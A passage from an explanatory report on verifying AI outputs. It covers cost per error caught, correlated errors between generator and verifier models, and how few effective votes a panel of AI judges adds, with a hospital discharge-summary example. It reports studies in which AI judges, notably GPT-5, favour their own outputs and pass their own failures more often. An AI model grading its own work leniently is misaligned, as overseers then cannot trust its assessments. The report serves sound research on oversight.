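The price per check is hard to interpret on its own, because most checks of a good generator's work find nothing. A more useful figure is the cost per error caught. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches, f the share of right outputs that it wrongly flags, c the price of a check, and a the cost of looking into one flagged output. Then

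cost per error caught = [c + a(ed + f(1 − e))] / (ed)

The banking study has data on this, although it counts criteria rather than whole deliverables. In one pass over all 24 tasks, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash caught an average of 716 unmet criteria, missed 115 and raised 111 false alarms, for $9.81. The AI's price works out to 1.4 cents per error caught. If a banker then spends five minutes on each objection, which costs about $4 at GDPval's wages, the total rises to about $4.60 per error caught, and more than 99% of that is for the banker's time.

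False alarms also add up when a rubric is long. The AI judge that Poeltl and colleagues used wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that a spreadsheet satisfied. But it applies up to 109 criteria, so a perfect spreadsheet checked against all of them would get about two false alarms on average. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of getting none is 14%. The researchers therefore let a spreadsheet pass with a few violations. The judge also missed 11.1% of the real violations, so some faulty spreadsheets will pass too.

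A cost comparison must also include the cost of missed errors, which can reverse the ranking of two checkers. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 discharge summaries are wrong. The hospital can buy a quick AI check or a thorough one, or have a doctor read every summary. Each AI check wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries, and a doctor rereads all flagged summaries for $20 each. All the prices and catch rates in this example are invented.

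| | Quick AI check | Thorough AI check | Doctor reads all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per summary | $0.05 | $3 | $20 |
| Errors caught (of 100) | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| Cost of checks and rereading | $1,750 | $5,500 | $20,000 |
| Cost per error caught | $44 | $69 | $222 |
| Total if a missed error costs $50 | $4,750 | $6,500 | $20,500 |
| Total if a missed error costs $500 | $31,750 | $15,500 | $25,000 |
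| Total if a missed error costs $5,000 | $301,750 | $105,500 | $70,000 |

The quick check has the lowest cost per error caught, but if a missed error costs $500, the hospital pays twice as much overall with the quick check as with the thorough one. The checks should be compared on the cost of each additional error caught. The thorough check catches 40 more errors than the quick check for an extra $3,750, or $94 each, so it saves money whenever a missed error costs more than that. The doctor catches another ten for an extra $14,500, or $1,450 each. A stroke that a blood thinner would have prevented costs far more than $1,450, which is a good argument for using the doctor if the catch rates are right.

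The hospital's doctors may well catch fewer than 90% of errors. Reviewers in the studies described earlier caught between 16% and 44% of known errors. A doctor who caught 44% would cost more than the thorough check and miss more errors. The hospital therefore needs to measure its own doctors' catch rate before it can say what their reviews are worth.

Catching each error also costs more as the generator improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 summaries were wrong, the thorough check would cost about $519 per error caught instead of $69, because the hospital would still pay for 1,000 checks and about 50 false alarms.

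Dücker and colleagues' results include a similar choice between two real models. When they replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol, the F1 score fell slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. Per pass, GPT-6.1-Sol caught 92 more errors, raised 155 more false alarms and cost about $10 more. At $4 per objection, each additional error caught cost about $11. A wrong figure in a takeover model could easily cost a bank more than that, so GPT-6.1-Sol may be the better buy despite its lower score.

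### What can't a bigger budget fix quickly?

Specialists take years to train, and many are busy. GDPval's experts needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Dücker and colleagues could afford to label only 24 of the 100 available banking tasks. Poeltl and colleagues had experts grade just 12 of their roughly 2,000 spreadsheets because grading is so slow. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce a GDPval deliverable that took 109 minutes to review. At that rate, one copy running continuously would keep about 24 reviewers busy.

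The wait for an expert can be longer than the review itself. A discharge summary that needs ten minutes of a cardiologist's time may sit in a queue all weekend, and the family doctor might see the patient before the summary arrives. An AI verifier can start at once and run many checks in parallel. Dücker and colleagues limited each Gandalf session on the banking tasks to 29 minutes.

Confidentiality restricts the use of both human and AI checkers. A hospital may not be allowed to send patients' notes to an outside specialist or an AI company, and a model run on the hospital's own computers may be less accurate. Confidentiality also limits the published evidence. GDPval left out tasks that needed personal data or proprietary software, and Poeltl and colleagues wrote their tasks from scratch partly because real financial data is often too sensitive to release. A bank or hospital therefore can't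 assume that published catch rates apply to its own files.

An AI verifier also needs expert time before it checks anything. Poeltl and colleagues spent about 2,095 person-hours on their benchmark, including its tasks and rubric. To test the AI judge, they prepared a correct and a faulty example for each of the 109 criteria it applies. They used one list of criteria for all tasks because separate rubrics are costly to write and impractical to test criterion by criterion. A model can draft a rubric cheaply, but somebody still has to decide whether the criteria are the right ones. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the median drafting cost was $1.16 per programming task, or about 25 cents when the model could reuse stored text.

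Suppose the hospital pays two doctors $20 each per summary to label 300 summaries, which costs $12,000. Spread over 100,000 summaries, this adds 12 cents to each check, but over 5,000 summaries it adds $2.40, nearly doubling the price of the thorough AI check.

The hospital also has to replace some of these labels when its verifier or its documents change. In the banking study, the switch to GPT-6.1-Sol more than doubled the false alarms, although the F1 score barely changed. Archipelago, another verifier in that study, gave the wrong verdict on 10.3% of the banking criteria but on 21.8% of the criteria for personal errands such as booking appointments and sending messages. A hospital that tested its verifier on cardiology summaries would need new labels before relying on it for surgery summaries.

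## Why do AI checkers repeat the generator's mistakes?

AI models tend to get the same questions wrong, and often give the same wrong answer. An AI verifier is therefore most likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. Even if two models are each right 90% of the time, the second may miss nearly half of the first one's errors if their mistakes overlap as much as those of current models seem to.

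### How much difference does the overlap make?

Suppose the hospital's generator gets a discharge summary wrong with probability p₁, and the verifier gets the same case wrong with probability p₂. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong with probability p₁p₂. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a standard result from statistics for mistakes that are not independent.

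Let E₁ be 1 when the generator is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let E₂ be the same for the verifier. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the probability of a shared error. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is that average minus p₁p₂. The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

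P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose the generator and verifier are each wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so the verifier misses 10% of the generator's errors. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, where 0.09 is the variance of each model's errors (0.1 × 0.9). The verifier then misses 46% of the generator's errors. Out of 1,000 summaries, 46 wrong ones would get through instead of 10.

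A correlation of 0.4 between two models' errors is realistic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that a program could grade. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions.

The hospital could try to reduce shared errors by finding a more accurate verifier or one whose mistakes overlap less with the generator's.

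| Change | Verifier's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Generator's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| Halve the verifier's error rate | 5% | 0.4 | 3.1% | 31% |
| Halve the correlation | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| Halve both | 5% | 0.2 | 1.8% | 18% |

Halving the correlation helps slightly more than halving the verifier's error rate. But Gorbett and colleagues warn that a verifier whose mistakes differ more from the generator's may also make more of them. If the correlation fell to 0.2 but the verifier's error rate rose to 20%, both models would be wrong in 4.4% of cases, and the hospital would gain almost nothing.

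You can't tell from each model's accuracy how often both will be wrong on the same case. If the generator is wrong 10% of the time and the verifier 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 5% of cases when the verifier fails only where the generator does.

The calculation assumes that a verifier misses an error exactly when it would have made one in the same place. Chen measured the correlation between models answering questions, and checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A verifier that works out its own answer will also notice a problem whenever the two models are wrong in different ways. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's text than when both judge the same fixed claims, as in their experiments. The 46% is therefore an illustration, and the hospital would do better to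 measure the figure directly, by collecting summaries its own generator got wrong and counting how many the verifier passes.

Some shared errors can be detected without reference labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models accept both claims, they share an error. After correction for a general tendency to say yes, this test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent with each other and the test could not detect the shared error.

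### How often do two models give the same wrong answer?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

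Random choice is a low baseline for this comparison, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and two unrelated models might both choose the same one. But plausible wrong options don't obviously explain why some pairs of models overlap more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models matched 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer, and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture.

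More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Sharing a developer added only about two percentage points on HELM.

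Better models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared errors can fall even when the overlap is greater. Suppose both error rates in the hospital example fall from 10% to 5% while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Shared errors fall from 4.6% of summaries to 3.1%, so patients are safer. But the verifier now misses 62% of the generator's errors instead of 46%, and the hospital benefits less from paying to run it.

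Some pairs of models often gave the same wrong answers for no apparent reason. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Choosing a verifier from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes from the generator.

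### How does the overlap distort a judge's scores?

Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate models as judges, treating each model's answers as the answer key. When such a judge gets a question wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and accepts wrong answers that match its own.

Suppose a judge gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and scores a weaker model and a stronger one. Suppose also that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

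| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 900 |
| Right answers that the judge marks wrong | 50 | 120 |
| Wrong answers that the judge marks right | 90 | 48 |
| True score | 70% | 90% |
| Score from the judge | 74% | 82.8% |

The judge rates the weaker model too highly because many of that model's errors match the judge's own, and the model is seldom right where the judge is wrong. The stronger model is often right in those cases, but the judge marks its correct answers wrong. As a result, the judge's scores show a gap of about 9 points between the two models, when the real gap is 20.

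Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A similar problem can arise with older judges. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that judges that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, underestimated how good those models were at mathematics.

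In this test the judges never read the other models' answers, since a program only compared the letters they had chosen. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had judges read and grade written answers. To measure how alike two models are, they devised a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

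CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is how often the two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, given the probability each assigns to every option. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

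Goel and colleagues used nine AI judges to score 39 models on 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate CAPA, a measure of how similar two models are. The judges decided whether the written answers were right, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves.

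Accurate models deserve high scores and may also resemble a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score was then between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

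This is good evidence that choosing a judge other than the generator doesn't remove the bias. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, since it uses multiple-choice results, whereas the judges graded written answers.

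### Does this hold for the models of 2026?

Both 2025 papers tested models that are now old. Goel and colleagues used judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generation, and the newer models that Kim and colleagues tested were about as old. Most current models reason at length before they answer, which could plausibly remove many of the careless mistakes that older models shared.

Recent models still share errors, however. Chen measured the correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 in models in use in mid-2026. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models of various ages and found significant overlap among the newest, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

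*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But forecasting tends to produce high correlations, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens. That figure therefore shouldn't be used in the formula for checking discharge summaries.

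It is less clear whether overlap still grows as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that overlap grew with accuracy when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. None of the 2026 studies above repeats that comparison with current models. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes a model's individual errors faster than the errors it shares with others, but it relies on the two 2025 papers for support. The assumption is reasonable but has not been established for the latest models.

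### Do models prefer their own work?

A model that checks its own output is the most extreme case of similarity. Researchers reported in 2023 and 2024 that AI judges favored their own text, a tendency known as self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues linked it to a model's ability to recognize its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found the same link in newer models.

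A model may prefer its own work because the work is better. If GPT-5 writes better programs than its rivals, a fair judge should give them higher marks, even if that judge is GPT-5. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at requirements that an output had definitely failed to meet. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed such failures in its own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, while a judge that passed 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' would have a ratio of 1.5.

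On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the judges read each program and predicted whether it would pass particular tests. Running the programs showed which predictions were right. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right overall, but its ratio was about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and several smaller models showed little or no self-preference. The effect was weaker on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as avoiding commas. Nearly all the judges had an average ratio above 1, but for most the difference from 1 was not statistically significant.

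The ratio of 20 could reflect repeated misunderstandings rather than GPT-5 recognizing its own programs and going easy on them. If it misunderstood a programming problem when writing the solution, it will probably misunderstand the problem again when checking it. In a hospital, the mistake gets through either way, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Hiding who wrote a summary might reduce favoritism, but it can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

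Favoritism is easier to suspect when the grading criteria leave room for judgment. On HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a group of judges. The problem was worse for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. Some judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick, were less likely to overrate their own answers than other models' answers. These results are less certain than those for programs, because the reference labels came from a majority vote of five AI judges rather than physicians. But GPT-5's self-preference fits with GDPval, where OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader was less reliable when grading OpenAI's own capable models.

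### What causes shared errors?

One likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same text. If a false statement is common on the internet, models from every company may learn it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. In most of these shared errors, the models credited a script with a feature it didn't have, and 44% of the shared errors were about whether a script was used for religion.

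Fukui attributes the pattern to the text that all four models learned from. This seems plausible, since four competing companies are unlikely to have introduced the same odd beliefs about obscure alphabets on purpose. But the study did not examine the training text. Some of the errors about religion might also come from how Fukui's database defines religious use, in which case the models' answers were defensible. Even with that feature excluded, 97 shared errors remain.

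Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which can pass on the older model's habits. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out tasks. On a scale of how similarly two models use tools, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72. The training very probably caused the change, because the researchers compared the same model before and after it. However, the scale measures behavior, so the increase doesn't show that the Qwen model also picked up Claude's factual mistakes.

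The evidence about later training is weaker. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like, and they tend to use similar methods. Goel and colleagues found that overlap in errors rose more steeply with accuracy among models that had this further training. They also suggest that a different internal design may not be enough to make a model's errors more distinctive.

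*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looked for signs that models produce text in similar ways. The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. Two texts share a lot of structure if they compress much better together than separately. Models whose answers shared more structure also gave the same wrong answers more often on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy, the meaning of their answers and how tempting each wrong option was. The correlation was modest, averaging about 0.22 in magnitude, but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. It could come from any stage of training or from the settings used to run the models.

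Missing information is a much simpler cause and has the clearest evidence, because researchers can supply the information and see what changes. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, verifiers did little better than guessing when they checked claims without the source document, and much better with it. If the hospital gives both its generator and its verifier only the last two years of a patient's notes, both will miss a stroke from ten years ago, however different the two models are. This is also the easiest cause to fix, since the hospital can give the verifier the full record without knowing how either model was trained.

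### Could hard questions or wrong answer keys explain the overlap?

Any two models will tend to fail on hard questions. Suppose 22% of the hospital's cases are complicated, and every model gets 46% of those wrong and none of the others. Each model is then wrong about 10% of the time. If their mistakes on the complicated cases are independent, both are wrong in 0.22 × 0.46 × 0.46, or about 4.6% of all cases. That is the same result as in the first example, and the correlation is again about 0.4, although the two models share only their difficulty with complicated cases.

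In this situation the verifier still misses 46% of the errors, so the hospital has just as much reason to worry. But it would need a verifier that was better at complicated cases. Looking for one that was just less similar to the generator would be a waste of time.

Difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of the overlap. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kuai and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. For each pair of models, they used the failures of the other 16 models to estimate how hard each question was, then calculated how often the pair would fail together if difficulty were the only link. Many pairs failed together significantly more often than that.

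The remaining overlap also seems to affect judging. Kuai and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B judge other models' answers. The judges were more likely to wrongly approve answers from models whose unexpected failures matched their own (correlation 0.51). The ordinary error correlation, ρ in the formula, was almost unrelated to these wrong approvals (0.06). So a published error correlation may be a poor guide to which model is the worst verifier for a particular generator.

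However, the 0.51 correlation is not very robust. It comes from a measure that gives more weight to failures on easy questions, on the grounds that two good models should rarely both fail them. When the researchers weighted all questions equally, the correlation dropped to 0.29, and on a separate mathematics benchmark it was 0.03.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate 529 quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Such questions make it easier to tell difficulty from a shared mistake. If a question is merely hard, some estimates should be too high and others too low, whereas a shared mistaken belief should make them wrong in the same direction.

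The models mostly erred in the same direction. When one model's average estimate for a question was far too high, another model's tended to be too high as well, with a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure, and measures that limit their influence give about 0.65. Part of the pattern arises because all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 remained after removing that trend. Asking the same model repeatedly also helped little, as averaging 30 of its answers typically reduced the error by less than 2%.

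Faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern. If the official answer is wrong and all the models are right, a researcher will count their correct answers as a shared error, as must have happened with some questions in Humanity's Last Exam. To look for this, Fortuna and Bertalanič picked out the 29 questions (5.5% of the total) on which the models broadly agreed but differed from the official answer by a factor of more than 30. The researchers could check the true value for only four, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

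Removing all 29 questions reduced the models' average common error by only 5.3%, so wrong answer keys explain little of the overlap in this study. The audit would have missed faulty keys on questions where the models disagreed, but those questions contribute less to the appearance of a shared mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič don't claim to know what causes the overlap. Possible causes include similar training text and questions whose wording misleads every reader in the same way. They tested only fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the models that a hospital would use today.

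## Does a different model, or a panel of models, give an independent check?

A different model usually checks an output better than the model that generated it would, but the check is rarely independent. Adding more models therefore helps less than adding independent judges would. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would. A panel can still be useful, mainly because it is hard to know in advance which model is best, and because disagreement between models helps identify outputs that need a closer look.

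### Does a verifier from another family catch more errors?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics and Sudoku to graduate-level science questions. One model solved a problem. A verifier then read the problem and the solution, reasoned about them, and marked the solution "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier could be the same model, another model from the same family, or a model from a different family.

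The researchers measured how much each verifier helped with a quantity they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = verifier's precision − generator's accuracy

In the first example of 1,000 discharge summaries, 90% of the summaries were right and the checker's precision was 96.6%, so its gain was 6.6 percentage points. A checker that accepted everything would be 90% accurate but have a gain of zero. With the worse generator, which was right half the time, the same checker had a precision of 76% and a gain of 26 points. Like precision, the gain depends on the generator as well as the checker.

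If the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, the share of right answers moves from the generator's accuracy towards the verifier's precision, as long as the generator sometimes gets the answer right. The predicted gain is therefore the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem. The actual improvements followed the predicted gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

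Models gained least from checking their own work, slightly more from checking the work of a model in the same family, and most from checking the work of a model in another family. This is partly because models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Self-checking added almost nothing for the study's strongest models, which came from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 solutions and 73% of DeepSeek ones, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model has already checked its work this way, asking it to check again mostly repeats that step.

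The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of changing families. A strong model's own solutions contain few errors, which leaves a verifier little to improve. A verifier can add at most 5 percentage points when the generator is right 95% of the time, but up to 40 when it is right 60% of the time. When a strong model checks other families, many of the generators are weaker, and Lu and colleagues averaged over all of them instead of matching generators for accuracy.

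Their results on similarity are more informative. For 12 of the models, they measured how close in meaning two models' solutions were. The more alike the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, even among the 108 pairs from different families. Coming from a different family is therefore only a rough sign that a verifier will catch the generator's errors. This is a correlation, though, and it might arise because strong models write similar solutions and also make subtler mistakes.

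The gains were larger for mathematics and logic than for factual questions, which fits the earlier results on Sudoku and trivia. This suggests that a second model will help the hospital more with adding up the stroke score than with a medical fact neither model has learned.

The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, much smaller than the best current ones. The finding about self-checking may well carry over, since current models also check themselves as they reason, but the gains may differ in size.

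### Why did another study find so little benefit?

Gorbett and colleagues, whose formula for shared errors appeared earlier, reached a much less encouraging result. They had 15 open models from five families judge fixed claims known to be true or false. To compare families, they used probes rather than the models' written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They built the probes in two ways, called mass-mean and logistic.

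| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. Two models share some errors by chance, and lower correlation reduces only the rest. Among families with more than one model in the study, chance accounted for about five percentage points of the shared errors with mass-mean probes, for both same-family and cross-family pairs. The part due to correlation fell from 4.9 points for same-family pairs to 3.8 for cross-family pairs. With logistic probes, it fell only from 4.6 to 4.3.

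Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the apparent disadvantage of mixed pairs with logistic probes disappeared, and both kinds of pair shared 8.4% of errors. Mixing families still gave no benefit with these probes and a benefit of about one point with the others.

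Individual pairs of models shared between 0.5% and 29% of errors, a much wider spread than between the averages. A hospital would therefore gain much more by finding a pair that shares few errors than by insisting on models from two different companies.

The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues' clearest result is that models check their own work poorly, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had models judge short claims that none of them had written. A verifier that reads a full solution may accept it because the reasoning resembles its own, but a claim such as "61 is smaller than 72" contains no reasoning.

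The two studies also covered different subjects. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic. Gorbett and colleagues took most of their claims from tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension and from film reviews, where a verifier has fewer shortcuts for checking them. They also switched off extended reasoning, while Lu and colleagues had every verifier reason in writing before its verdict.

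One measure can also change without the other. Verifier gain depends on how many right answers the verifier accepts, which has no effect on shared errors. Suppose the hospital's worse generator gets 500 of 1,000 summaries wrong, and two verifiers each accept 150 of the wrong ones. If the first accepts 80% of the right summaries and the second accepts 95%, their precision is 73% and 76% respectively. The second has a larger gain, although both let through the same number of errors.

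Neither paper tests these explanations, but their practical advice is compatible. The hospital should avoid using the generator as its own verifier, then compare several other models on errors its generator has made. Accuracy should count heavily in that comparison. When Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' direct yes-or-no answers, adjusted to say "true" equally often, mass-mean probes cut shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer overall, and their errors were no less correlated than those of the direct answers.

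### What can contradictions reveal without an answer key?

Gorbett and colleagues' test with opposite claims, described earlier, can prove without reference labels that two models share some errors. The table shows what the test can reveal about one model's verdicts on a pair of claims.

| "61 is smaller than 72" | "61 is larger than 72" | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | Nothing; the verdicts are consistent and right |
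| Rejects | Accepts | Nothing; the verdicts are consistent and wrong |
| Accepts | Accepts | The model has accepted a false claim |
| Rejects | Rejects | The model has rejected a true claim |

If two models both reject "smaller" and accept "larger", their shared error stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know which number is larger.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The test shows that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs, but it doesn't detect the other 4%. No analysis of the unlabeled verdicts can raise that minimum without assuming something about which claims are true. The only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, which is too high to be of much use.

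On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The test could prove only 2% to 11% of them false. It also works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a hospital would most like to use, because such models can still be consistently wrong. With mass-mean probes on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the test exposed just 5% of the shared errors.

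The hospital could ask its two models to judge "the notes record an earlier stroke" and "the notes record no earlier stroke". If both models missed the line about the stroke, they would reject the first statement and accept the second, and the test would not reveal the error. It would reveal a model that agrees with whatever it reads, because that model would accept both statements. The statements have to contradict each other for this to work. "The patient takes aspirin" and "the patient takes warfarin" could both be true, so accepting both would not show that a model had failed.

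Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. It did just as well with one model's internal activity as with both models' combined, so comparing the two models didn't help. It worked fairly well on the kind of claims it was trained on, but much less well on new datasets.

### Why should a majority vote help?

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on voting. If every voter is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is more reliable than any one voter, and it becomes more reliable as the group grows. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine judges, this rises to 98%, because at least five would have to be wrong on the same case.

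If the nine judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the other eight votes are worthless. Real panels fall somewhere in between. Researchers describe them by their effective number of votes, which is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation over all pairs of them. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. To derive it, record each judge's error as 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose every judge's errors have the same variance, σ². The sum of k errors has k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances that average φσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

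σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average error of n independent judges has a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance for a panel whose errors are correlated, and solving for n, gives the number of independent judges the panel is equivalent to. When the correlation φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes, and when φ is 1 they count as one.

| Number of judges | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.95 |
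|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.05 |
| 21 | 21 | 4.20 | 2.39 | 1.05 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.05 |

A panel of any size has at most 1/φ effective votes, where φ is the correlation between its judges. At a correlation of 0.39, going from nine judges to 21 adds only about a fifth of an effective vote, while keeping nine judges and cutting the correlation to 0.2 adds well over one.

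The last column roughly matches what happens when one model votes repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up of one Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries made up of one MiniMax model. Combining different model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt.

### What did nine judges add?

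*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. The main task was to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the reference label was the most common answer among 100 people.

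The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. A typical group of five judges already had 1.96. All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

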